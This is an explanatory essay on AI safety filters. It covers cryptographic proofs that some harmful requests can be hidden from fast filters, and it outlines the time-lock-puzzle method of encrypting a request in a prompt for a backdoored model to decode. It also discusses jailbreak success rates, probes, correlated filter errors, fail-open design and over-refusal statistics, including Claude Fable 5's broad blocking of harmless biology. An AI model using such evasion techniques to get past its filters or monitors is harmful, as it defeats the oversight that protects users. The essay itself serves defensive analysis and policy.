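Even a filter that works as intended misses some harmful requests. Better training can reduce the number, but in July 2025 a group of cryptographers and AI researchers proved that, for some models, no amount of training would enable a filter to catch every harmful request.

In *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (2025), Ball, Gluch and colleagues studied filters that read the prompt but can't look inside the model, and run much faster than it does. They proved that someone could build a model that no such filter can protect. The proof assumes, as much of cryptography does, that certain calculations have no shortcut.

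A text classifier that many companies share is usually this kind of filter, because it has to work with many different models and return results quickly.

### How a request can hide from a faster filter

The proof uses a time-lock puzzle, a calculation that its maker can finish quickly but everyone else has to work through step by step. For a small example, start with 2 and square it six times, each time keeping only the remainder after dividing by 77. The results are 4, 16, 25, 9, 4 and finally 16, which is the answer. Squaring six times is the same as computing 2^64. The maker knows that 77 is 7 × 11, so she knows from a standard theorem that the remainders of powers of 2 repeat every 6 × 10 = 60 exponents. She can replace 64 with 64 − 60 = 4 and get 2^4 = 16 straight away.

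A real puzzle uses far more squarings and a number so large that nobody else can find its two factors. Extra computers don't help, because each squaring needs the result of the one before.

Ball and colleagues use such a puzzle to hide a harmful request inside an innocent prompt:

1. The attacker encrypts the harmful request, with the puzzle's answer as the key.
2. Language models choose their words partly at random. The attacker has one write an innocent prompt, but gives it the puzzle and the encrypted request in place of random numbers.
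3. The filter reads the prompt. It can't distinguish the hidden puzzle from random numbers in the time it has.
4. The protected model works back from the words to the numbers, solves the puzzle, decrypts the request and obeys it.

The prompt that triggers the hidden behaviour might be a question about posting lithium batteries. It looks like any other customer's question, so the filter can't block it without blocking honest customers too. Ordinary testing would be unlikely to reveal the behaviour, because ordinary prompts almost never trigger it and the model answers honest customers normally.

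The researchers assume, for two reasons, that the filter is weaker than the model. A company with an equally capable filter could use it in place of the model, and someone would then have to make sure the filter itself was safe.

They also considered filters that rewrite prompts instead of rejecting them, since rewriting might destroy the hidden message. Their proof covers only rewrites that a watermark (a hidden pattern that identifies a model's text) could survive. No known watermark survives every edit, so the proof might not apply to a filter that rewrote prompts thoroughly enough. Such a filter might also change what honest customers were asking.

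### Answers whose harm appears later

Under a separate theorem, a filter that checks answers can still fail when the harm is hard to recognise. This holds even though the filter receives both the prompt and the answer, and even if it has more computing power than the model.

Ball and colleagues give the example of a business plan that cuts costs by subtly recommending that a company exclude clients with certain characteristics. The harm might become clear only after the company followed the plan. In the proof, the model hides a puzzle in a normal-looking answer, and the puzzle would take any practical filter too long to solve. A mathematical function represents the outside world, which has much more time. The function solves the puzzle and assigns the answer a harm score, which neither the model nor the filter can look up.

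The proof therefore uses a specially chosen measure of harm as well as a specially chosen model. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (March 2026) restates the result in different notation, which makes this easier to see. In that version, prompts that were benign under the original measure count as harmful under the new one.

The theorem is not about cases where people can easily tell whether an answer is harmful, such as recipes for bombs. Ball and colleagues acknowledge that an output filter is trivial to build for those cases.

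### What the theorems leave open

The theorem about prompts depends on a model built to decode hidden requests. Marinov and Fitzgerald (2026), in *Lecture 18*, their notes on a lecture Gluch gave at MIT, explain that the theorem does not show that attackers can already get past the safeguards of any particular model on the market. Ball and colleagues concede that their model may be contrived, but say that artificial-looking weaknesses have become real ones before, such as the flaw that let someone steal over $60 million from programs on the Ethereum blockchain in 2016. That is a fair warning, but one example doesn't show how often this happens.

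The theorems also do not give a failure rate. A filter could catch 99.9 percent of the harmful requests people actually send and still be unable to detect the ones in the proof.

The theorem about prompts also applies only to filters that are far faster than the model. If the model can take t steps for each token, the theorem applies to filters limited to fewer than about t^ε steps in a row, where ε is a number between 0 and 1 that depends on the puzzle. For example, if ε is one half and the model takes a million steps, the theorem applies to filters limited to about 1,000 steps, but not to one that takes 100,000, a tenth as many as the model.

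In the conference version of the paper, *Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment*, Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2026) conclude that filtering needs computing resources comparable to the model's, as well as access to its internals. This is a stronger claim than the theorem supports, since the theorem shows that filters with much less computing power than the model can fail, but not that every filter with less power must. Marinov and Fitzgerald point out that even a filter as powerful as the model might fail if attackers designed prompts specifically to fool it. Quanta Magazine's *Cryptographers Show That AI Protections Will Always Have Holes* (2025) goes further than the conference paper, applying the result to any filter-based system and any future technology.

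The 2026 version also includes small experiments in which jailbreaks often got past two open filters, but we can't tell from these results how a better filter would do.

The theorem matters most to a regulator that wants to require one filter for every model. Ball and colleagues point out that such a filter would have to work for any model, so a single counterexample disproves a general guarantee. A regulator could still certify how often a filter caught harmful requests on the models it tested. The greatest danger would come from a model whose maker nobody trusts, such as an open model that a hostile company had retrained to decode hidden requests. Anthropic and Google have no reason to train the models they are trying to protect to do this, though Ball and colleagues note that models sometimes develop unintended harmful behaviour.

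### Filters that look inside the model

The proof doesn't cover filters that can look inside the model. The model has to decode the hidden request to obey it, so traces of the request may appear in its activations, the intermediate numbers it computes. A probe that reads those numbers might detect the request without having to solve the puzzle itself.

*Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (2026) makes a similar point about safety tests. Testers who can see only a model's answers may never come across the rare input that makes it misbehave. If they can look inside the model with a probe, the result depends on how accurate the probe is. The paper scores a probe as the share of bad cases it catches plus the share of good cases it passes, minus 1. A probe that catches 80 percent of bad cases and passes 95 percent of good ones scores 0.75, and one that guesses at random scores 0.

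Probes can compete with much larger text classifiers on ordinary requests. In *Safety Beyond the Interface*, Khatri, Prabhu and Neogi (2026) trained a probe less than 0.2 percent the size of Llama 3.1 8B, the model it read. They compared classifiers by F1, a score out of 100 that falls with both misses and false alarms. On one set of labelled prompts, the probe scored 83.5 and Llama Guard 3 scored 77.3. On another set, the probe scored 82.7, below the best guard model's 89.9. The probe ran in under a millisecond.

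Khatri works for a company called Wrynx, and the comparison scores come from other papers. More importantly, the researchers didn't test the probe against people trying to fool it. Cunningham and colleagues tested probes against jailbreaks and found them about as robust as separate classifiers. Their probes did worse when they read fewer of the model's layers (the successive stages of its computation), and Khatri's probe reads only the last one. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) cites other research in which probes detected high-stakes conversations and deceptive intent, often earlier than text classifiers.

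A hostile model maker might be able to hide from probes too. *Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics* (2026) describes a model that misbehaves on inputs chosen with a secret cryptographic key, and argues that no probe could learn to predict which inputs those are. But the proof assumes that a probe can't see the model's internal calculation, which probes are designed to examine. The paper only conjectures that the result also holds for probes that can see it.

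Since companies can't share a probe between different models, a regulator could require a common text filter as a minimum and let hosts add probes. Ball and colleagues also want government auditors to have access to models' internals, which would let auditors use their own probes.

### One filter or twenty

Suppose 20 companies run assistants, each with a filter that misses 5 percent of harmful requests, and someone sends the same harmful request to all of them. If the filters' errors are independent, the chance that every filter catches it is 0.95^20, or about 36 percent. That leaves a 64 percent chance that at least one company lets it through. If all 20 companies share one filter with the same settings, that chance falls to 5 percent, but any request the filter misses gets through at all 20.

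| Different filters in use | At least one company lets it through | All 20 let it through | Average number that let it through |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, shared by all 20 | 5% | 5% | 1 |
| 2, each used by 10 | About 10% | 0.25% | 1 |
| 20, one each | 64% | Almost never | 1 |

Sharing a filter makes the companies' misses happen together but doesn't change the average number of misses. For weapon instructions, one answer from any company may be enough, so a shared filter looks much better. For theft, the number of companies that fail matters more. A thief who plants instructions in delivery notes can steal far more parcels if the trick works at all 20 companies. A compulsory insurance fund for harm that certified layers miss would also face claims from all 20 companies at once.

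The 5 percent figure assumes that the attacker tries only once. If each of ten rewordings had an independent 5 percent chance of getting past the shared filter, an attacker who tried all ten would succeed about 40 percent of the time. The attacker could also practise on one company's assistant and then use the successful wording at the other 19. But the supplier can close the gap at all 20 companies with a single update.

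### Different brands, similar mistakes

Filters from different suppliers probably don't make mistakes independently. They may share a base model or public training examples, and some requests are hard for any classifier to judge.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the wrong answers of more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that both answered wrongly chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time on average, compared with a third of the time if they had chosen at random. Models from the same company or with the same basic architecture agreed more often, but more accurate models also agreed more often, even when they came from different companies. One model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer more than 99 percent of the time, although the researchers knew of no publicly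 stated link between them.

The 60 percent figure doesn't apply to the calculation for the 20 companies. It measures how often two models give the same wrong answer when both are wrong, but two filters that both miss a harmful request always give the same wrong answer, "safe". The calculation needs to know how often filters miss the same request, and to measure that, someone would have to run them all on the same set of harmful requests.

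Suppose, for example, that 3 percent of harmful requests get past every filter, and that filters fail independently on the rest, so that each misses 5 percent overall. If companies use 20 different filters, a harmful request has about a 36 percent chance of getting past at least one and a 3 percent chance of getting past all 20. With a single shared filter, the chance of getting past it at every company would be 5 percent. Using different filters would therefore give companies little protection against failing together, and an attacker could still try one company after another until a filter missed the request.

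Kim and colleagues found a similar pattern in simulated hiring. Each company interviewed the top quarter of applicants, as ranked by a language model. If 20 companies had ranked applicants at random, about 0.3 percent of them would have got no interview. When each company used a randomly chosen model, about 20 percent got none. If every assistant uses the same filter, people whose harmless requests it flags could likewise find that changing assistants doesn't help.

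Correlated mistakes could also distort certification. When the researchers used one model to mark another's answers, it tended to overrate less accurate models, especially those from the same company, because it accepted mistakes it would have made itself. A certifier that used an AI model to grade filters would need people to check a sample of the grades.

### A faulty update to a shared security product

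A shared component can also fail without any attack, because of a software error. CrowdStrike sells Falcon, a security program that monitors customers' computers for signs of attack. On 19 July 2024 the company sent out a faulty update that left more than 8 million Windows computers restarting over and over, according to TechTarget's *CrowdStrike details errors that led to mass IT outage*.

The update contained new rules for recognising attacks, not a new version of the program. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) explains that rules of this type had 21 fields, but the program supplied only 20 values to compare with them. Earlier rules accepted anything in the last field, so the program never needed the missing value. One of the new rules did need it, so the program tried to read past the end of its data and crashed. Because part of Falcon runs in the kernel, the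 core of the operating system, the whole computer crashed too.

Testing missed the error because all 12 automated test cases accepted anything in the 21st field, and the software that checked new rules relied on Falcon supplying all 21 values. Falcon also had a certificate from Microsoft's programme, but the programme tests each new version with the rule files that exist at the time, so it couldn't have tested a file that CrowdStrike wrote later. An AI filter could fail in the same way if its certificate covered the classifier but not later changes to its policy.

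By 29 July about 99 percent of the affected program's Windows installations were online again. Some variety within the one supplier's product limited the damage. CrowdStrike's *Technical Details* explains that computers running Linux or macOS had no trouble because they don't use that rule file.

A bad update to an AI filter could stop thousands of assistants from answering, though it wouldn't normally crash customers' computers. It could also make the filter pass everything, which would be harder to notice than a crash because few people complain about getting the answer they asked for.

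### Staged updates and a second supplier

CrowdStrike now plans to release each new set of rules to a small group of computers first, then to larger groups, and to withdraw it if problems appear. If it had sent the July update to 1 percent of the affected computers and stopped when they crashed, about 80,000 would have failed instead of 8 million. The company also lets customers decide when and where to install these updates.

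Releasing filter updates to one group at a time would work well for catching an update that blocked too much, because complaints and refusal rates would rise in the first group. To detect an update that missed more harmful requests, the supplier would also have to send known examples through the filter at each stage. Staging also delays urgent fixes. If a supplier spent a day on each of four stages, attackers could keep using a known jailbreak against the last group for three days after the first group got the fix. The mandate could include an emergency procedure with shorter stages and limit how long a deployer may postpone an update. Anyone checking installations by remote attestation would have to accept both the old and new versions during the rollout.

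A second supplier would keep half the companies running if the other supplier's update failed. Companies could also keep the second filter as a backup if both filters used the same interface. But if both ran on the same cloud host, an outage there could stop both.

If a system ran two filters on every request and blocked anything either one flagged, a harmful request would get through only if both missed it. If each filter missed 5 percent of harmful requests independently, only 0.25 percent would get through. But if each also wrongly flagged a different 1 percent of harmless requests, customers would face twice as many wrong refusals as with one filter. If the filters tended to make the same mistakes, more harmful requests would get through and fewer harmless ones would be refused.

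Engineers can also limit how much else fails when one component crashes. CrowdStrike promised to work with Microsoft on safer access to the kernel, according to SecurityWeek. An AI filter that runs separately from the assistant can crash without crashing the assistant, but the assistant then needs a rule for what to do without the filter's verdict.

### When the filter doesn't answer

A system that fails open lets requests through when the filter isn't working. One that fails closed blocks them until the filter recovers.

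The parcel company handles 100,000 messages a day, 10 of them harmful. If its filter stops for an hour, blocking everything (failing closed) stops about 4,200 messages, while letting everything through (failing open) admits fewer than one harmful message on average. Failing open looks sensible for a single company whose assistant can do little damage. If 2,000 companies of that size shared the filter, failing closed would block more than 8 million messages in the hour, and failing open would leave about 830 harmful ones unchecked.

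Those averages assume that attackers behave the same during an outage as on any other day. Attackers would send more harmful requests once they knew the filter was down, and if they could cause the outage themselves, failing open would let them switch the filter off. With a shared filter, they could do that to every company at once. Failing closed is therefore safer for models that could give serious help with weapons, even though it inconveniences many people.

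A gentler option is for the system to return to the previous version of the filter, which would solve a problem like CrowdStrike's if the old version were still available. The system could also send requests to a less capable model until the filter recovered, so that customers could still track their parcels.

A mandate would have to say which of these options deployers may use and how long an assistant must wait for a verdict before treating the filter as broken. Otherwise a company that disliked the filter could choose to fail open, set the limit at one millisecond and never receive a verdict in time.

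## What the layer costs in refusals, delay and quality

Companies that dislike a filter usually dislike its effect on their product. A safety layer outside the model leaves the model's weights unchanged, though people often say it "degrades" the model. If the layer lets a request and its answer through, the customer gets the same answer as without it, perhaps a little later.

The layer can refuse a harmless request or send it to a weaker model, and each check takes time and money. A filter that stops an answer halfway can also break its format. If a parcel company's program needs a tracking number, a date and an address, it may be unable to use an answer that ends after the date. Apple's guardrails have a permissive mode, but it works only for plain text, so programs that need structured output can't use it.

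Some safety components change the model's internal computation while it writes, so they can alter answers that no filter flagged. Engineers can limit this by making the change only when a detector fires. *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026) tested this on two open models, RWKV-6 and Zamba2, with 100 harmless but provocative prompts each. The detector never fired, so the models refused as often as before. RWKV-6 refused 32 percent of the prompts with or without the intervention.

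### Average quality, and who gets less than the average

Suppose the layer sends a share f of requests to a fallback model. Then:

average quality = (1 − f) × main model's score + f × fallback's score

Suppose the main model scores 80, and the layer sends the 5 percent of requests it flags to a fallback model that scores 60. The average score is then 0.95 × 80 + 0.05 × 60 = 79. In a field where the layer flags 90 percent of requests, the average is 62. A virologist might get answers little better than the fallback's while the company truthfully reports an overall loss of one point. If the layer refuses flagged requests instead, they score zero, and the averages drop to 76 overall and 8 in that field.

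The formula treats flagged requests as typical. If the layer mostly flags advanced chemistry, and the main model is much better at it than the fallback, the true loss is larger than the formula gives. A careful test would score both models on the flagged requests. It would also leave out requests that the layer was right to flag, since a worse answer for someone building a bomb isn't a loss.

### A million requests, and one long task

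Even a filter more accurate than the parcel company's will mostly flag harmless requests if harmful ones are rare. Suppose a host handles a million requests, 100 of them harmful. If its filter catches 95 percent of the harmful requests and wrongly flags 0.5 percent of the rest, it flags 95 harmful requests and about 5,000 harmless ones. For half of the flags to be correct, the false positive rate would have to fall to about 0.01 percent.

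If the filter wrongly flags 0.5 percent of the calls it checks, it will rarely block a person who asks one question, but an agent may need dozens of checks to finish one task. For an agent that makes 50 tool calls, the chance of at least one wrong block is 1 − 0.995^50, or about 22 percent. Keeping that chance to 1 percent would require a filter that wrongly flags only about one call in 5,000.

The calculation assumes that errors are independent, but they often aren't. *Language Is a Security Surface for Agent Guards* (Demirkiran and Ernstberger, 2026) describes one instruction for which a guard blocked 12 percent of the agent's steps in English and 92 percent when the instruction was translated into Turkish. When errors cluster like this, the same number of false alarms interrupts fewer tasks, but retrying won't help the customers whose tasks are interrupted.

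Fewer false alarms let agents finish more work. *Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents* (2026) tested guards on agents that plan physical tasks. When one guard, EMBGuard, received the agent's camera image as well as the text, its false positive rate fell from 26.76 to 18.12 percent, and the agent's task completion rate rose from 45.15 to 50.67 percent. The image also made the guard less sensitive to danger, so more attacks got through.

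### What Anthropic measured

The prototype of Anthropic's classifiers that refused about 44 percent of ordinary traffic was an extreme case. Sharma and colleagues report that an improved version covering the same kinds of weapons refused about 1.74 percent. A version covering only chemical weapons raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points on 5,000 randomly chosen conversations and added 23.7 percent to the cost of running the model. It reduced the success rate of jailbreaks from 86 percent to under 5 percent.

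An increase of 0.38 percentage points is about 19 conversations out of 5,000, so sampling error alone could put the true figure between about 0.2 and 0.55. The classifiers also affected chemists more than other users, wrongly flagging 1.50 percent of chemistry questions from MMLU, a broad set of exam questions, and 26.05 percent of those from GPQA, which is much more advanced.

For the final system in the follow-up paper, Cunningham and colleagues report a refusal rate of 0.05 percent and compare it with the earlier 0.38 percent. That comparison exaggerates the improvement. When they compared four designs on production traffic, their version of the earlier design refused only 0.073 percent:

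| Design | Computation (earlier design = 100) | Requests refused | Serious vulnerabilities found per million attack queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate request and answer classifiers | 100 | 0.073% | 18.7 |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 0.038% | 8.9 |
| Two-stage cascade | 27.8 | 0.036% | 8.8 |
| Final design with a probe | 3.5 | 0.050% | 5.1 |

Refusals therefore fell by about a third from the first design to the last, and the two designs in between refused even less. Computation fell by much more. Cunningham and colleagues found that the probe on its own flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the separate classifiers did. Scientists could again face more refusals than the average over all traffic suggests.

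These are Anthropic's figures for its own product, and outsiders can't examine the traffic behind them. The 0.05 percent includes every refusal, some of which may have been justified. It comes from a December trial that didn't block anyone, so it can't show how often people would have rephrased a blocked question and been blocked again.

A filter that looks for more kinds of harm will usually make more mistakes. *PGuard*, also reporting on its own product, says the filter intercepted 3.69 to 5.05 percent of harmless text requests from real traffic, at least 70 times Anthropic's figure. The two companies have different users and thresholds, and Anthropic's classifiers look only for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A mandate limited to those weapons would probably inconvenience far fewer people than one covering insults, medical advice and everything else on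 a typical hazard list.

### Comparing suppliers

Kuamr, Birur and colleagues (2025), in *No Free Lunch with Guardrails*, compared cloud companies' filters, open classifiers and general models that they instructed to act as filters. They ran each on sets of harmless and harmful prompts and measured its delay. Scores run from 0 to 1, and higher is better:

| Filter | Harmless prompts that look harmful | Harmful questions | Delay on harmless prompts |
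|---|---|---|---|
| Azure | 1.000 | 0.010 | 0.07 seconds |
| Bedrock | 0.938 | 0.922 | 0.20 seconds |
| Llama Guard | 0.971 | 0.897 | 1.54 seconds |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, short instructions | 0.963 | 0.925 | 0.58 seconds |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, told to reason first | 0.821 | 0.983 | 1.84 seconds |

Azure scored 1.000 on harmless prompts, but so would a filter that never flags anything, and Azure scored only 0.010 on harmful ones. It may have missed harmful prompts partly because none of its four main categories covers a polite question about fraud. Telling Gemini to reason first helped it catch more harmful questions, but also tripled the delay and produced more false positives. If every prompt in the harmless set is harmless, a score of 0.821 means that the filter wrongly flagged about 30 percent of them.

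The same filter can do well on one kind of harmless text and badly on another. Bedrock scored 0.978 on ordinary instructions but 0.112 on a popular collection of prompts that tell a chatbot to play a role. The filter probably classifies these prompts as attempts to override the deployer's instructions. Bedrock would therefore seem much worse to a company whose product depends on role-play than to one whose product answers questions about parcels.

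Kumar and colleagues work for Enkrypt AI, whose own filter did well in the tests with a delay of only 0.05 seconds, so their ranking needs independent confirmation. They conclude that stronger protection necessarily reduces usability or speed. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (2025) likewise found that no guard it tested had both very few misses and very few false positives. But these results are for particular filters at particular settings. Anthropic's final design had fewer vulnerabilities, refused less often and used less computing power than its first one, so better engineering can improve all three at once.

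### Tests built to provoke false alarms

Ordinary traffic contains few difficult cases, so researchers collect them. XSTest contains harmless prompts with alarming words, such as a question about how to "kill" a computer process. *A Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning Framework for LLM Guardrails* (2026) reports that its own guard wrongly flagged 4.80 percent of them. On average across XSTest and a similar collection called OR-Bench, PGuard's versions wrongly flagged between 6.12 and 15.35 percent of prompts, and a competitor called SIREN wrongly flagged 22.41 percent.

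These rates overstate what most customers would experience. In *HE-Guardrail* (2026), Llama Guard rejected 2.20 percent of 1,000 OR-Bench prompts and 1.37 percent of 805 general instructions.

A safety component can wrongly flag harmless prompts more often when they contain several suspicious words. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) tested harmless prompts containing words that are common in attempts to override a model's instructions. IBM's Granite guard flagged 1.77 percent of prompts with one such word and 10.62 percent of those with three. Llama Guard 4's rate rose from zero to 2.65 percent, which was only three prompts.

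Google's ShieldGemma made no mistakes in that test, but *TRACE* found that ShieldGemma models blocked large amounts of safe content. A certifier who used only one of these tests could misjudge the filter. A threshold set on one collection of harmless text may also not work for another. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, set several filters to block 1 percent of one collection of harmless instructions and found that they blocked different shares of other harmless collections.

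In specialist work, it can be hard to tell which part of a system is refusing. *BioFirewall* (2026) asked three Claude models to screen biological sequences. Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Opus 4.8 refused to engage with similar shares of the toxins (82.8 and 76.4 percent), but Sonnet also refused 37.6 percent of the harmless sequences, compared with 6.6 percent for Opus. Claude Haiku 4.5 refused no sequences of either kind. These differences would matter a great deal to a biologist, but the results don't show whether the models or filters outside them refused.

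### Language and dialect

To isolate the effect of language, Demirkiran and Ernstberger started with 1,220 steps from agents doing banking, travel, messaging and office tasks, and translated only the user's original request into German, French, Turkish, Swahili and Amharic. They left the tool calls and everything else unchanged, so any consistent change in a guard's verdict came from the language of the request.

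A medium-sized open model, Nemotron 3.5 30B, wrongly blocked harmless steps 4.7 percentage points more often when the request was in German and 5.0 points more often when it was in Amharic. A smaller one, Nemotron Nano 9B, missed attacks 7.4 points more often in Amharic. But translation lowered the false positive rate of a guard called ShieldAgent by about 4 to 8 points. The strongest commercial models' results changed by at most about one point.

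However, a guard can give consistent verdicts because it doesn't take the user's request into account. This was apparently true of Gemini 3.8 Flash, which gave the same verdicts when the researchers removed the request. Such a guard might let the parcel agent change an address when the customer had only asked where her package was. Both researchers work for a security company, Kontext, but they have published their test and all the verdicts for others to check. If their results are confirmed, choosing a small guard to save money would hurt speakers of less common languages the most.

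Classifiers can also flag some dialects of English more often than others. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (Sabadin, Harding and Kingston, 2026) reviews earlier research in which classifiers labelled tweets in African American English offensive up to twice as often as other tweets. Changing the threshold may not fix this. *How AI Fails* (2025) found that one toxicity classifier had a higher false positive rate for African American English at every threshold except the extremes. These classifiers judged social media posts, so guard models for chatbots may do better or worse.

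Flag rates also vary with whom a text mentions. According to *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (2026), Llama Guard flagged 19.4 percent of texts that mentioned men and 30 to 32 percent of those that mentioned women or nonbinary people. These figures alone don't prove that the filter is biased, because people may write more abuse about women.

Sabadin and colleagues also tested five open moderation systems in 11 languages. In 51 of the 55 combinations, the system was worse than an individual native speaker at telling harmful messages from harmless ones that resembled them. They warn that if a company reports only false positives, the language its filter handles worst can look the most fairly treated, because a filter that can't process a message may let it through. Llama Guard 4's lower false positive rate outside English could be misleading for the same reason.

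### Delay and price

Kumar and colleagues measured delays ranging from about 0.04 seconds to almost 9 seconds. For an agent that makes 50 checked calls in a row, the slowest filter would add more than seven minutes.

Most of a safety check's delay can come from steps other than classification. *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action* (2026) measured a median delay of 67.6 milliseconds per tool call from its own check, or about 3.4 seconds over 50 calls. Starting a program and passing data to it took nearly all of that time, while classification took about a millisecond at most. Running the filter in a trusted execution environment would add more delay.

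A guard's mistakes can make its delay look smaller. In the study of agents that plan physical tasks, safe tasks took 0.91 times as long with one version of Llama Guard as with no guard, perhaps because wrongly blocked tasks ended early. With RoboSafe, the slowest guard, they took 20.4 times as long.

Prices for simple decisions have dropped sharply. In *Signpost*, Goldstuck describes Jev, a small model that only chooses among answers the customer supplies, such as "allow" and "block". Jev costs $0.042 per million input tokens, while OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol costs $4. If the parcel company checked 100,000 messages a day at 500 tokens each, it would pay about $2 a day for Jev or $200 for GPT-5.6 Sol, before any charge for the larger model's output. Cloudflare says its competing model decides in about 39 milliseconds, compared with 524 for Jev. The prices come from the sellers and the timings from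 Cloudflare, and neither measures how well the models would recognise a harmful request.

According to *Exstill* (2026), a paper about a chip for language models, OpenAI monitors all tool use by outside customers of its Astra model for signs that the model is misbehaving, and says this takes significant computing power.

### Compared with safety training inside the model

Training a model to refuse can also reduce its reasoning ability. Researchers call this the "safety tax", which *SAVeR²* (2026) defines as the drop in reasoning performance after safety training. *Safety Tax* (2025) trained open reasoning models on two sets of safety examples. One set, SafeChain, reduced average reasoning accuracy by 7.09 percent. The other, DirectRefusal, made the models safer but reduced accuracy by 30.91 percent.

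Safety training can lower a model's score even on maths problems that no filter would flag. Suppose it lowers the main model's score from 80 to 75 on every kind of question. If refusals score zero, an outside layer that refused flagged requests would have to flag 6.25 percent of them to lower the average by the same five points. A layer that sent flagged requests to a fallback model with a score of 60 would have to flag 25 percent. For most customers, then, a fairly accurate outside layer is likely to lower quality less than careless training would, though a specialist whose questions it keeps flagging might prefer the training.

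The loss of reasoning ability from safety training, known as the safety tax, also depends on how the training is done. *ThinkSafe* (2026) had models write their own safety examples and kept those a separate filter accepted. Training on these examples made the models much safer while their reasoning stayed competitive. The tests covered only single questions and relatively light retraining.

*Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) compared safety training with added checks on seven ordinary tests of maths, coding and knowledge. Models with a deeper form of safety training often refused harmless questions at double-digit rates. The paper's own probe-based method refused almost none and did better than Granite's outside guard. This is direct evidence that an added check can cause fewer wrong refusals than training, but the researchers who ran the comparison also developed the method that did best.

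Deployers usually add a layer to a model that already has safety training, so their customers face refusals from both. Alotaibi and Ahmed found that adding a guard model to an older open model raised refusals of harmless prompts from 8 to 26 percent. They also ran seven safeguards together. Tests of each safeguard alone suggested that the combination would refuse 60 percent of harmless prompts, but it refused 83 percent. Some of the safeguards alter the prompt or add instructions before it reaches the next one, so anyone who requires several layers has to test them together.

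## Claude Fable 5: one model with and without its safety layer

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released one model under two names. Claude Fable 5 was available to anyone and had a separate safety layer. Claude Mythos 5 had some of those safeguards lifted, and only a small group of cybersecurity and infrastructure organisations could use it. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) confirms that the two have the same weights. If they perform differently on the same task, the safeguards are the likely cause.

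Mythos 5 kept some safeguards, so this is an imperfect comparison of one model with and without a safety layer. The two versions also have different users, so comparing how often real customers have problems would reveal little about the layer's effect. The fairest comparison is to test both versions on the same benchmark tasks.

### What sends a request to the older model

At launch, whenever Fable's classifiers flagged a request in Anthropic's own apps, the apps sent it to the older Claude Opus 4.8 and notified the user. Anthropic named three subjects that trigger the switch: cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation, which means using one model's answers to train a competitor. A fourth safeguard covered work on building the most advanced language models, and at first it operated in secret.

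The classifiers check everything the model reads, including files and web search results, according to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*. A user who asks for a summary of a web page could therefore trigger the switch with a paragraph she has never seen. The conversation then stays on the older model until she changes it back, so one false positive can lower the quality of the work she does in the meantime. Even after she changes it back, the same text may trigger the classifiers again.

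Anthropic covered so much biology because the model had become good at real research. In one test, models predicted how genetic changes would affect the outer shell of a virus that delivers gene therapies. Mythos-class models beat specialised protein models without any training for the task. The same skill could help someone design a dangerous virus, and Anthropic was no longer sure that its older, narrower filter for bioweapons was enough.

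Anthropic therefore launched Fable with almost all biology blocked. At that setting, even "What is protein?" could get an answer from the older model instead of Fable. *Anthropic Claude Fable 5 Safeguards Block Requests on Cybersecurity* (2026) quotes a statement in which a spokesperson called the safeguards "overly conservative" and said this was necessary to release the model safely. Andrej Karpathy, a well-known researcher who had joined Anthropic the month before, praised the model but called the safeguards "a little too trigger-happy".

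Security researchers had reason to complain too. Attackers exploit the same software flaws that defenders try to fix, so a request to find flaws could come from either. Anthropic's classifiers blocked these ambiguous requests, plus a "safety margin" of requests that were probably harmless. Within days of the launch, Anthropic acknowledged that many users found the safeguards too broad.

In Anthropic's tests, the classifiers' broad coverage stopped Fable from making any progress on a set of offensive cybersecurity tasks. The fallback was switched off, so flagged requests got no answer, and nobody was trying to evade the classifiers. In a programme that paid for successful attacks, outsiders spent more than 1,000 hours trying to evade them without finding a "universal" jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of harmful behaviour. The UK's AI Security Institute made progress towards one in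 a brief test.

### Scores with and without the layer

According to the system card, Fable 5 scores about as well as Mythos 5 where the classifiers don't trigger, and about as well as Opus 4.8 where they do. Mythos 5 is far ahead of Opus 4.8 in exploit development, so the safety layer removes most of the new model's advantage there.

Few published results put a number on the difference. The clearest pair comes from a later version, Fable 5.2, and its counterpart Mythos 5.2. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* gives these scores:

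| Test | Fable 5.2, with the full layer | Mythos 5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Scientific research by an agent (Terminal-Bench-Science) | 74.6% | 75.3% |
| Cyberattack scenarios (CyScenarioBench) | Not given | 76.3% |
| Rediscovering known software flaws | Not given | 89.6% |
| Designing proteins that bind to a target | Not given | 85.1% |

The layer lowered the score on the research test by at most 0.7 points, a difference that could also be due to chance. Under the averaging formula in the previous section, flagging about 3 percent of the tasks would explain the gap if the fallback model scored 50 percent. Fable 5.2 scored 22 points higher than Fable 5.1 on the same test, so a customer doing this kind of work gained far more from the newer model than they lost from the layer.

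The missing scores matter more, because they are in the fields that the layer covers. A security researcher choosing a model can see how well Mythos 5.2 performs but not how well Fable would. Fable 5 also had no score at launch on ProgramBench, in which a model has to reconstruct a program. Digital Applied (2026), a technology firm's blog, says the system card gave no score because the task sets off Fable 5's cyber classifiers.

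An independent comparison shows that Fable was still the better choice for general work. *Behold Mythos!* reports that Fable 5 with fallback scored four points higher than Opus 4.8, the next-best model, on a broad index compiled by the firm Artificial Analysis. The index had no score for Mythos 5, so it doesn't show how much performance customers lost because of the safety layer.

### Two percentages that measure different things

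At launch, Anthropic said that fallback happened in less than 5 percent of sessions. It gave a figure of about 0.03 percent of traffic for the safeguard on building advanced language models. The two figures are not directly comparable, because the second covers only one of the four subjects and counts traffic instead of sessions. Both are separate from the 0.05 percent of requests that an earlier Anthropic system would have refused in its December 2025 trial.

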